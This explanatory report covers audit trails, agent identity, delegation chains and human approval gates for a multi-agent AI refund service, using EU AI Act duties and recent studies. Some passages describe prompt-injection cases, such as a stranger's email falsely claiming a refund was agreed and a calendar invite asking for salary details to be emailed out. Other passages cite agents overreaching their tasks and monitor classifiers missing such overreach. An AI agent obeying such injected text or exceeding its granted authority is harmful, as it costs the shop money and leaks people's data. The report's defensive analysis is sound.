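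The *Singapore Consensus* from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) is more developed, but it describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Its companion report on agents divides responsibility for auditability among three roles. Developers should build the reasoning traces and user-facing interfaces already described, along with logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use of the agent, protect the logs, make tampering evident and set up alerts on the audit data. Whoever runs the orchestration layer is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

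In the refund service, the shop has all three roles. If it replaced its email agent with one from an outside company, that company would become a developer and would have to build its own logging, but the shop would still have to connect the email to the refund. The AI Act's logging articles don't include that last duty, which is also the hardest to carry out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for some of their other principles.

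They also describe regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12, one of their main examples, explicitly requires only that the trail be automatic. A builder who wants evidence that will hold up in a dispute should aim for all three properties, but shouldn't tell a client that Article 12 explicitly requires them all.

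### Duties, evidence and dates

The table covers both versions of the shop's service, with the shop as provider and deployer. The evidence column gives a practical interpretation of each duty, and in most rows the law does not prescribe these exact records.

| Duty | Applies to | Evidence needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Both services | Training given to the people who run and supervise the agents | Binding since February 2025, amended July 2026 |
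| Tell customers they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Probably both | The notice, and where customers see it | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| Keep accounts for VAT | Both services | Each refund or sale, with its amount and a link to the original order | Binding now; storage periods vary by country |
| Log events automatically (Article 12) | Credit service | Logs from all four agents, including handovers, and one past decision reconstructed from them | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
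| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Credit service | A retention policy that names this system, and someone who can retrieve the logs | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Enable and assign human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Credit service | Named reviewers, their training and powers, records of overrides, and a tested stop procedure | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Inform loan applicants (Article 26) | Credit service | The notice, and the time each applicant received it | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
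| Agree access with suppliers (Article 25) | Credit service, except for most free and open-source tools | Signed agreements covering the log data the shop needs | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Keep one coherent trail across agents and organisations (*Singapore Consensus*) | Both services | A shared identifier that links every agent's records for one request | Voluntary |
| Follow NIST's single-agent and multi-agent overlays | Neither yet | None, because NIST has published no text | Planned, with no date |

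## Tracing each action to an agent and to the person who authorised it

A shared identifier lets an accountant collect every record of one refund, but the accountant also needs to know which agent took each step and who authorised it. Whether the records show this depends largely on the credentials the agents use to log in to other systems.

### What a shared account hides

The quickest option is for the agents to share one service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose all four refund agents log in to the order database and the payment company as "refund-service". The payment company then records the kettle refund as "refund-service, $40". Any of the four agents could have ordered that payment, and so could a developer who had copied the password to fix something.

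With the prototype's log, the accountant could infer which agent had made a payment. With a shared account, the accountant can't, because the account needs the permissions of all four agents, so the records agent can now make payments too. The agents could write their own names in the shop's log, but an attacker who controlled one of them could write any name.

Letting an agent use a person's own login is arguably worse than giving it a shared account, because the record then names the wrong actor instead of leaving the actor unidentified. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo criticise both practices for undermining accountability. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, in which 43% of organisations still relied on shared or generic service accounts and 31% said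 agents sometimes operated under a person's identity.

### Separate identities, sponsors and limits

The first step is to give each agent its own identity and credential. Surapani and colleagues want the identity record to cover the running copy of the agent, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, and the scope and duration of its authority. They also want a new review whenever an agent gains a tool, because its powers can grow without any change to its code. If the shop approves the records agent in January and gives it a tool for sending email in March, the agent then has a power that the original approval didn't cover. When the shop stops using an agent, it should mark the identity as retired and keep it so that an auditor can still look it up.

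Each agent needs a named human sponsor who answers for what it does. Suppose Joan Petrie, the shop's finance manager, sponsors the payments agent and has signed a policy that allows refunds of up to $200 without individual approval. She never sees the kettle refund, but her policy authorises it. If she leaves, the shop has to appoint another sponsor and record the date, or the agent will keep acting for someone who no longer works there.

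Credentials should be short-lived. A static API key, in effect a long-lasting password for software, doesn't prove who is using it, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys in settings files and logs. A token that works for one request and expires after 15 minutes is much less useful to a thief. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) also requires whoever presents the token to hold a matching cryptographic key.

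Surapani and colleagues have the system first authenticate the agent's program itself, then grant authority for a particular action only after checking the request. This avoids the apparent problem that an agent needs a credential before it can ask for one. They also point out that a token can outlast its task. If the customer withdraws the request after two minutes, a 15-minute token remains valid for another 13 unless the shop revokes it.

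Finally, authority should only narrow as it passes from one agent to the next, which security engineers call attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* represents the actor as a chain. Each entry records who held the authority, what they could do when they passed it on, when they did so and how long the grant lasts. With K₀ as the permissions of the first party and Kₙ as those of the agent that finally acts, the authority for an action is

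K = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

The symbol ∩ means overlap, so an action needs permission from every link. Suppose Petrie's policy allows $200 per refund, the orchestrator passes on permission to refund $40 on one order, and the payments agent's account at the payment company has a limit of $1,000. The payments agent can refund only $40, and only on that order.

The chain stores permissions as they stood at the time of each action. If Petrie lowers the limit to $100 in February, an accountant in March can still see that a $150 refund in January was within the rules.

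### Five layers of authority

Surapani and colleagues divide authority into five layers, numbered from 0 to 4. The top layer is the human whose request or consent starts the work. The layers below are, in order, the operator, which configures the agents and sets their policies, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tools that carry out the action. Authority should decrease down the layers, and every important action should be traceable to a person.

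This suits their example of a travel agent that books a flight with the user's own money, but it fits the refund service less well. The customer starts the work but has no authority over the shop's money. That authority comes from Petrie, who belongs to the operator's layer. The record therefore needs to name both the person who asked and the person who authorised. *SentinelAgent* (2026) requires every delegation chain to start with a human user, but if the shop entered the customer there, its accountant still couldn't tell who authorised the payment.

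### The kettle refund, hop by hop

*AIP* (2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol, in which a token grows as work passes from one agent to another. The person or system that starts the work signs a root block, which sets the permitted actions, a budget limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with its own name, the recipient's name, narrower permissions and a purpose. The agent that finishes the work can add a last block with the result and the cost. If any block widens the permissions, the token fails verification.

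The table applies this pattern to the kettle, with invented details.

| Hop | Authority passed on | Also in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie to the refund service | Refund orders up to $200 each | Her signature, the policy's version and its dates |
| Refund service to orchestrator | For request 4417 only: read the customer's message and orders, refund up to $200, send one email; expires in 15 minutes | The customer's message, the orchestrator's version |
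| Orchestrator to records agent | Read this customer's orders and refund history | Purpose: check the claim about the kettle |
| Orchestrator to payments agent | Check the payment on order 8812 and refund it once, up to $40, to the original card | Purpose, and the order details behind the amount |
| Payments agent to payment company | None; the agent makes the request with the shop's credential | Request number in the payment reference, and the company's receipt |
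| Orchestrator to email agent | Send one message to the address on the order | Purpose: confirm the refund |

Each grant after the first should also include a hash of the grant it came from, as in *SentinelAgent*, so that swapping a link leaves a mismatch. Before a payment goes through, software can follow the links from the payments agent back to Petrie. *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires this check to cover the signature, the narrowing of permissions and any revocation at every hop, without relying on earlier results, so if Petrie withdraws the policy at noon, a token issued at 11:55 stops working.

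Suppose the payments agent logs only its own name, as in "payments-agent, refund, $40, success". This is better than "refund-service", because the accountant knows which agent to examine. But the entry omits the customer's request, the orchestrator's instruction, the $40 limit and Petrie's policy. In the earlier toaster mix-up, the full chain would show that the orchestrator authorised $90 for a toaster in response to a message about a kettle. Without that chain, people are likely to blame the payments agent for the orchestrator's mistake.

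The shop doesn't need to adopt AIP to keep these records. Surapani and colleagues rate the evidence for this kind of token as between concept and prototype, and only within single organisations. A shop that runs all four agents could store the same fields in an ordinary database, with each row linked to the row that records its authorisation. Without the signatures, an auditor would have to trust whoever controls the database.

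Petrie's signature shows that someone used her key to sign the policy, but not that she meant the policy to cover this refund. Surapani and colleagues call this the intent gap and think more cryptography can't close it.

### The confused deputy

Even when the chain is complete, an agent can still make a payment that it should not have made. This can happen when the agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message includes a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays using a valid credential. The service that receives the payment order can confirm who is calling, but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

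The refund service reads emails from strangers. The kettle's buyer might write, "I paid $190 and your finance team has already agreed to refund it." If the orchestrator accepts this claim and skips the order check, it can issue a valid $190 grant, because its own limit is $200. Narrowing caps the loss, but the delegation chain for this refund looks as valid as the one for a legitimate refund.

Surapani and colleagues therefore want a second record, showing where the information behind each action came from. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation includes a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The software blocks both the salary lookup and the email because neither was part of the task and both came from untrusted text, so the block doesn't depend on anyone recognising the invitation as an attack.

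Every refund starts with a customer's message, so the refund service can't refuse every action prompted by untrusted text. It could instead require the amount, the order and the card to come from the order database, and record the source of each. The false claim about $190 would then fail before reaching the payments agent.

### NIST's advice and what current standards can express

NIST argues in its August post that much of the groundwork already exists. OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another, can issue tokens with narrow permissions, and SPIFFE can identify running programs. NIST recommends giving agents unique identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates them. It also mentions newer work such as Transaction Tokens, which would carry the context of a request along a chain of people and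 agents.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the second post in the series, came out on 27 October. The August post had promised a follow-up on the identity and authorisation principles needed for durable agent design. Both posts are part of a project that released a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine ways to trace an action to an agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the authority. The project is still accepting comments, and new material is due on a rolling basis, according to its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The tenets are non-binding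 guidance from work in progress.

Current standards can express parts of the kettle's chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth's token exchange can record a series of parties acting for one another and restrict who may act for whom. But it doesn't make the infrastructure narrow the permissions at each handover. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry details such as "order 8812, up to $40", but Surapani and colleagues note that there is no shared vocabulary for describing tasks this way. They also found that the July 2026 authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, cover only the hop from the agent's application to the tool's server.

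As of 16 August 2026, no working group at the internet standards body IETF had adopted the most comprehensive document in their review, a draft called AIMS. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which they assessed from its documentation, ties every call to a verified service role but leaves out the human sponsor. For now, a shop can buy separate identities and short-lived tokens, but it will probably have to keep its own record of the links between agents and Petrie's name.

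Newer proposals also differ in how they enforce the narrowing of permissions. *InterSAGE* (2026) distinguishes between tokens whose structure prevents permissions from widening and tokens that need a policy check at each hop, and places AIP in the second group. For that group, an auditor would also want evidence that the check ran.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran the survey online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

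The Alliance's wording is "to a human or system". The phrase "human sponsor" appears in Strata's account, which goes on to recommend the kind of product Strata sells. An organisation that could trace a refund only to "refund-service" might reasonably have answered yes to the Alliance's version, so the share that could trace it to Petrie may be below 28%.

Many of the remaining 72% could trace some of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that, of all the organisations surveyed, 46% could trace actions in some environments, 9% could not do so at all and 16% were unsure. The survey also counted organisations, not deployments. Surapani and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments.

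Nothing suggests that the sample of 285 was random, so the usual margin of error for that size, about five percentage points, cannot be assumed. Respondents also described their own abilities without having to demonstrate them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) similarly found that 68% could not clearly tell the two apart, but Aembit, another identity company, commissioned that survey. Together, the surveys are fair evidence that incomplete tracing is common, but poor evidence for any exact percentage.

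### When authority merges or adds up

The kettle's chain branches, but each agent in it gets its authority from one place. Suppose the marketing team launches a goodwill scheme that lets a second orchestrator tell the payments agent to send unhappy customers $25. The payments agent now has two sources of authority, and might combine them to refund $65 for a $40 kettle. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) addresses this by requiring each request to include the delegation path it relies on, while a policy outside the agent's control determines which paths are valid. This works when either source would be enough, but a $250 refund needs both the orchestrator's instruction and a manager's approval, and a single path has no obvious place for the approval.

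Ending the goodwill scheme is harder than starting it, because the payments agent should lose the authority it got from marketing but keep its authority to pay refunds. The same applies to any agent further down the chain. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to revoke one link without disturbing the others, and finds that OAuth, MCP, AIP and the agent messaging protocol A2A don't define exactly which authority should be lost. This comparison deserves some caution because the paper proposes a rival method, but Surapani and colleagues also list revocation across several hops as an open problem.

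A series of authorised actions can also add up to a result that nobody authorised. If one customer obtains five $190 refunds in a fortnight, each is below the $200 limit and can be traced back to Petrie, but nobody has approved the $950 total. A budget ceiling on each request's token doesn't prevent this, because each refund is a separate request. The shop can prevent this particular case by keeping a running total for each customer and checking it before every payment.

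It is harder to add up the information an agent has gathered. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts and infers relationships that no single source disclosed. *Bounded Agents* gives a simpler example, in which a token lets an agent read documents and send email but can't forbid it to email a confidential document to an outsider. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism and found that two partly limited what an agent could learn by combining permitted steps, while the other eight didn't limit it at all. A shop that relies on checking one call at a time will need someone to review its records across requests, by customer as well as by agent.

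## Designing approvals that people can carry out

Reviewing records across requests finds a wrong refund after the money has gone. For large refunds, the shop wants a person to check before the money is sent, so it uses an approval gate. The gate can easily record who made each decision, but whether it also stops wrong refunds depends on how many decisions reach that person and what information they can see when they decide.

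### Sorting the actions

The shop should start by listing every action its agents can take and working out, for each one, whether anyone can undo it, how much money it involves and how many people it affects. It should then give each action one of four treatments: software allows it, software blocks it, a person approves it beforehand, or software allows it and a person later reviews a sample of those actions.

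| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Value and reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo, though the agent now has the data | One customer | Allow |
| Refund up to $200 | Only if the customer pays it back | Small, one customer | Allow within a running total per customer; review a sample |
| Refund over $200 | Only if the customer pays it back | Larger, one customer | Approve beforehand |
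| Email the address on the order | No | One customer | Allow; review a sample |
| Email any other address | No | Possibly a stranger | Block |
| Email every customer | No | The whole customer list | Approve beforehand |
| Delete an order record | Perhaps, from a backup | One customer, plus the evidence for an audit | Block |

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a similar scheme for agents that manage servers. On live systems, reads run automatically, changes need approval and deletions are forbidden. On a developer's test system, the same changes run without approval.

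Sending every unclear case to a person for approval doesn't guarantee that the person will block the actions that overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, and people who saw only the actions that a model had flagged blocked 53.9%. A third group, which set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, blocked only about 40%.

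The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, and the difference between that group and the model-flagged group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, choosing "ask" clearly postponed most of the decisions. If the shop already knows that the email agent should never write to an address that isn't on the order, it should block those emails without asking its finance manager, Joan Petrie.

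### How many approvals people can handle

Having a person approve every tool call would take too much staff time. The refund service makes 12,000 calls a day (all the shop's figures are illustrative), and checking each one for 30 seconds would take 100 hours a day. The shop would need 13 people working almost eight hours each without a break, mostly to approve database queries.

Now suppose people review only refunds over $200, and 6% of requests lead to a proposal for one, which makes 120 a day. At four minutes each, enough time to read the customer's message and open the order, reviewing them takes eight hours. If the managers turn down 20, the shop pays the 100 large refunds a day assumed earlier.

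Eight hours of review a day is too much for one person because requests arrive seven days a week. The shop needs 56 hours of review a week, before allowing for holidays. If Petrie works alone from Monday to Friday, 240 refunds will build up each weekend. She can never clear them, because every weekday brings another 120, which is a full day's work.

A shop that can't staff this should raise the threshold and write down why. Otherwise its approvers will probably cope by spending less than four minutes on each refund, without anyone having approved the shorter reviews.

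### Checking calls automatically

The component that records every tool call becomes an enforcement point if it also checks each call against the rules before the action happens. It can then apply the treatments in the table and stop calls that look suspicious. Aegis, an enforcement point that shares some authors with *Auditable Agents*, extracts the text of each call's arguments (the details the agent sends, such as an amount), scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then returns "allow", "block" or "pending", and holds pending calls until a person reviews them on a dashboard.

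Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they took effect. These included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Aegis also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which would add about a twentieth of a second to a refund with six calls. For 99% of calls, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

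In the refund service, a 1.2% rate would mean 144 false alarms a day. At four minutes each, reviewing them would take a person 9.6 hours a day, more than the large refunds do. More than half of the queue would be harmless calls, and approvers would soon learn that the answer is usually yes. The rate comes from six calls out of 500, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.6%, or roughly 50 to 310 false alarms a day.

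The perfect score on attacks is harder to interpret. Someone chose those 48 attacks, so the score doesn't indicate what share of real ones Aegis would stop. Even with a random sample, stopping all 48 would be consistent with missing about one attack in 17. The score also doesn't show how Aegis would do against an attacker who studies its checks and adapts. For example, the earlier email falsely claiming that the finance team had agreed to a $190 refund would produce a payment call with an ordinary amount and a real order number. A scan for suspicious text would probably let that call through, but a rule that compares the amount with the order database would catch it.

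Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how auto mode's classifier, a model that decides whether a coding agent's action may go ahead, performed on real work. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by agents working for Anthropic's staff. At the refund service's volume, that rate would mean 48 wrongly blocked calls a day. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

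Consent is harder to judge in teams of agents because, when a subagent is checked, the orchestrator's instruction looks like an authorised user request. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the instruction can still be compared with what the user asked for.

### Naming the approver and showing them the action

The approval rule should name the people who may approve large refunds, and a deputy for each. They need the authority to refuse a refund and enough knowledge to recognise a bad one. They shouldn't approve refunds they set up themselves, though this is difficult to arrange in a one-person business. They have to record their decisions through a login that none of the agents can use, or the payments agent could approve its own refund.

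In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the approver sees who made the request, the reason for it, the exact arguments, and a preview of what would change. For the coffee machine, Petrie would see "$250, order 9034, original card", taken from the pending call. The agent's explanation should appear separately, if at all. Anthropic hides such explanations from the auto mode classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, and a persuasive one could mislead a person too.

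Seeing the exact arguments of an action may not be enough for an approver to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

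They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke a restriction. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
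| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, stating it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with this display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. They may also have been unusually alert because half of the actions they saw were unsafe, whereas Petrie might go for days without seeing a bad refund.

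A better display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. Petrie's screen should still include a line such as "fifth refund to this customer this month, $950 so far", but the shop should test the screen on refunds it knows to be bad before relying on it.

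### Binding the approval to one refund

Petrie approves the coffee machine refund at 10:02. The payment company's service is down, so the payments agent doesn't get through until 10:20. The last two columns show two things that could have happened in between.

| | Approved at 10:02 | Customer adds a grinder | Bank returns the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 9034 | 9034 | 9034 |
| Amount to be sent | $250 | $430 | $250 |
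| Card | Original | Original | Original |
| Order record | Version 7 | Version 8 | Version 8 |

In the grinder case, the customer writes again, asking to return a $180 grinder from the same order, and the orchestrator raises the refund to $430. If the approval record contains only "request 4630, approved", the payment software will find an approval and pay the full $430. The audit trail will then list Petrie as the approver of a refund she never saw.

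To prevent this, the enforcement point can compute a hash of the tool's name and exact arguments when Petrie approves, and again just before the payment. A payment of $430 gives a different hash, so the request goes back to her. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* binds approvals this way and makes them expire. The shop should also mark each approval as used, because the hash alone would let an agent make the same $250 payment twice.

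The hash check does not prevent a double refund in the bank case. The customer has also complained to their bank, which has taken $250 back from the shop and returned it to them. The payment at 10:20 is identical to the one Petrie approved, so the hash matches and the customer receives $500 for a $250 machine. The payments agent checked for an earlier refund, but it did so before Petrie saw the request.

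So the approval must also include the version of the state it was based on, meaning the order record, the refund history and the refund policy. If any of them has changed by 10:20, the approval lapses. The version should cover only the records that matter to this refund. If it covered the whole database, another customer's request would probably cancel the approval within a minute. A small gap remains between the last check and the payment, when the shop can lock its own order record but not anything at the customer's bank.

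### Timeouts and records

An approval needs one limit on how long the shop waits for an answer and another on how long the answer stays valid. The shop should never treat a missing reply as consent to a refund. If Petrie hasn't replied after two hours, for example, the request could pass to her deputy. After a day it could expire without a payment, and the customer would get a message about the delay.

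Doing nothing is safe while a refund awaits approval, because the shop can still pay tomorrow, but it isn't safe for every action. If an agent asks at 11:30 for permission to cancel a batch of duplicate payments due at noon, the shop could pay twice before anyone answers. The shop should decide in advance that such a cancellation goes ahead if nobody answers in time.

Auto mode also limits repeated attempts. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running where there is nobody to ask, auto mode ends the process.

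Waiting for approval also affects when credentials should be issued. The orchestrator's authority for the kettle expired after 15 minutes, and Petrie may well take longer to approve a coffee machine, so the shop should issue the authority to pay only after she approves. Until then the run has to pause, which requires saving its state.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval" for each tool call and records the decision. The record includes the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links it to the request. The design is fail-closed, so the system refuses to act when it can't make the record. For approvals, the shop should add the approver's name, the time, the hash, the state versions and a copy of what was on the screen, then sign the record so that later changes can be detected.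 The copy of the screen lets an auditor tell whether an approver ignored a warning or was never shown it. Rejected and expired requests need records too.

### What people do when software asks them

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

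Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so a finance manager who has to explain a missing $250 may read more carefully than they did. But the decline after 50 prompts is worrying for anyone who approves 120 refunds a day.

Simon Willison, an independent developer, points out that the classifier would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The human testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

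In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, though people also reject plans because they prefer another approach.

Some users avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

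Reviewers can't easily tell when they have missed something, but they do better when they take their time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

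Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the shop still has a reason to slip an occasional fake bad refund into Petrie's queue, provided the payment software would reject it even if she approved it. The shop would at least learn how often she catches one.

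Asking approvers how careful they are is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found some sign of extra effort in practice, with people exchanging 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labelling the code as AI-written made no statistically supported difference, while greater complexity made people more likely to accept a wrong change.

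### Approval beforehand, or monitoring with fast reversal

One argument for approval beforehand is that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Careful approvers also stop some mistakes. In Yan's experiment, the people who had to approve each action blocked more of the agent's excesses than either of the other groups, while letting through 94.1% of the actions the task required. Even Anthropic, whose figures show human reviewers performing poorly, advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

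The argument for monitoring is that approving each action takes attention that people could use to notice problems. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Surapani and colleagues likewise want people to be able to intervene during the work and contest the result afterwards.

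But interruptions are weak evidence of good oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% they found the agent slow or excessive.

Anthropic's later data on harm are more relevant. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

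Taken at face value, these figures support replacing some human approvals with automatic ones. They don't show that fast reversal works, because auto mode blocks actions before they happen. None of these studies measured how often people notice a bad action in time to undo it, or how much of the loss they recover.

For the refund service, I would require prior approval only for refunds over $200 and let software check the rest. The shop could also hold each small refund for two hours before sending the money, so that anyone who spots a problem can cancel it. The customer would hardly notice the wait, but the shop would have to hold the confirmation email as well.

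A person could then review 2% of the 1,880 requests that don't need approval. That is about 38 a day, or two and a half hours' work at four minutes each. If 1% of these requests end in a mistake, the service makes about 19 mistakes a day and the reviewer finds one every two or three days. A reviewer who suddenly starts finding three a day has good reason to stop the payments agent, but most of the affected customers will have to report the mistakes themselves.

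## Building an audit trail that can be trusted

When a customer does report a mistake, someone at the shop has to find that refund among the day's 2,000 requests and work out what went wrong. They need a full record of each event and some assurance that nobody has changed it since.

### The record of one payment

The coffee machine refund is a useful test because it didn't go smoothly. The payment software blocked the first attempt. Joan Petrie, the finance manager, approved the $250 at 10:02, but the payment company's service was down and the money didn't go out until 10:20. The table shows the record of the 10:20 payment, with invented details. The final column gives the source of each value, because the enforcement point can observe only some of them directly.

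| Field | Value | Audit question | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event number and time | 10, at 10:20:07 | What happened? | Enforcement point |
| Run identifier | 4630 | In what context? | The agent's token |
| Parent event | 5, the orchestrator's handoff | Who was responsible? | The agent's token |
| Retry of | 9, which got no reply | In what context? | Enforcement point |
| Agent | Payments agent | Who was responsible? | The agent's credential |
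| Sponsor | Joan Petrie | Who was responsible? | The shop's register of agents |
| Model and prompt version | The model's exact name, prompt 14 | In what context? | The software that runs the agent |
| Tool | Refund a payment | What happened? | Enforcement point |
| Arguments | $250, order 9034, original card | What happened, and did it comply? | Enforcement point |
| Basis for the arguments | Event 3, order record version 7 | In what context? | Enforcement point, after checking the order |
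| Result | Paid, with a receipt number | What happened? | Payment company |
| Rule applied | Refunds over $200 need approval (policy version 6); allowed | Did it comply? | Enforcement point |
| Approval | Event 8, by Joan Petrie | Did it comply, and who was responsible? | Approval screen |
| Previous hash, new hash and signature | Three long strings of characters | Can the evidence be trusted? | Enforcement point |

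Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of authority, the time and session, and evidence of where the information came from. The record above includes all of these except the scope, which an auditor can find by following the parent event back to the orchestrator's grant.

The version fields are easy to forget because they rarely change during a test, but in production two versions of an agent may run side by side. *AGENTSAFE*, a governance framework for agents (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), also proposes logging each version of a policy.

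### Blocked attempts, retries and handoffs

The payment is one of twelve events in the run.

| No. | Time | Parent | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:51:02 | None | Orchestrator reads the customer's message | Done |
| 2 | 9:51:10 | 1 | Orchestrator hands over to the records agent | Accepted |
| 3 | 9:51:14 | 2 | Records agent reads order 9034 | Found |
| 4 | 9:51:16 | 2 | Records agent reads the refund history | Empty |
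| 5 | 9:51:25 | 1 | Orchestrator hands over to the payments agent | Accepted |
| 6 | 9:51:29 | 5 | Payments agent checks the original payment | Paid, not refunded |
| 7 | 9:51:33 | 5 | Payments agent orders a $250 refund | Blocked, no approval |
| 8 | 10:02:00 | 7 | Joan Petrie reviews the refund | Approved |
| 9 | 10:02:04 | 5 | Payments agent orders the refund again | No reply |
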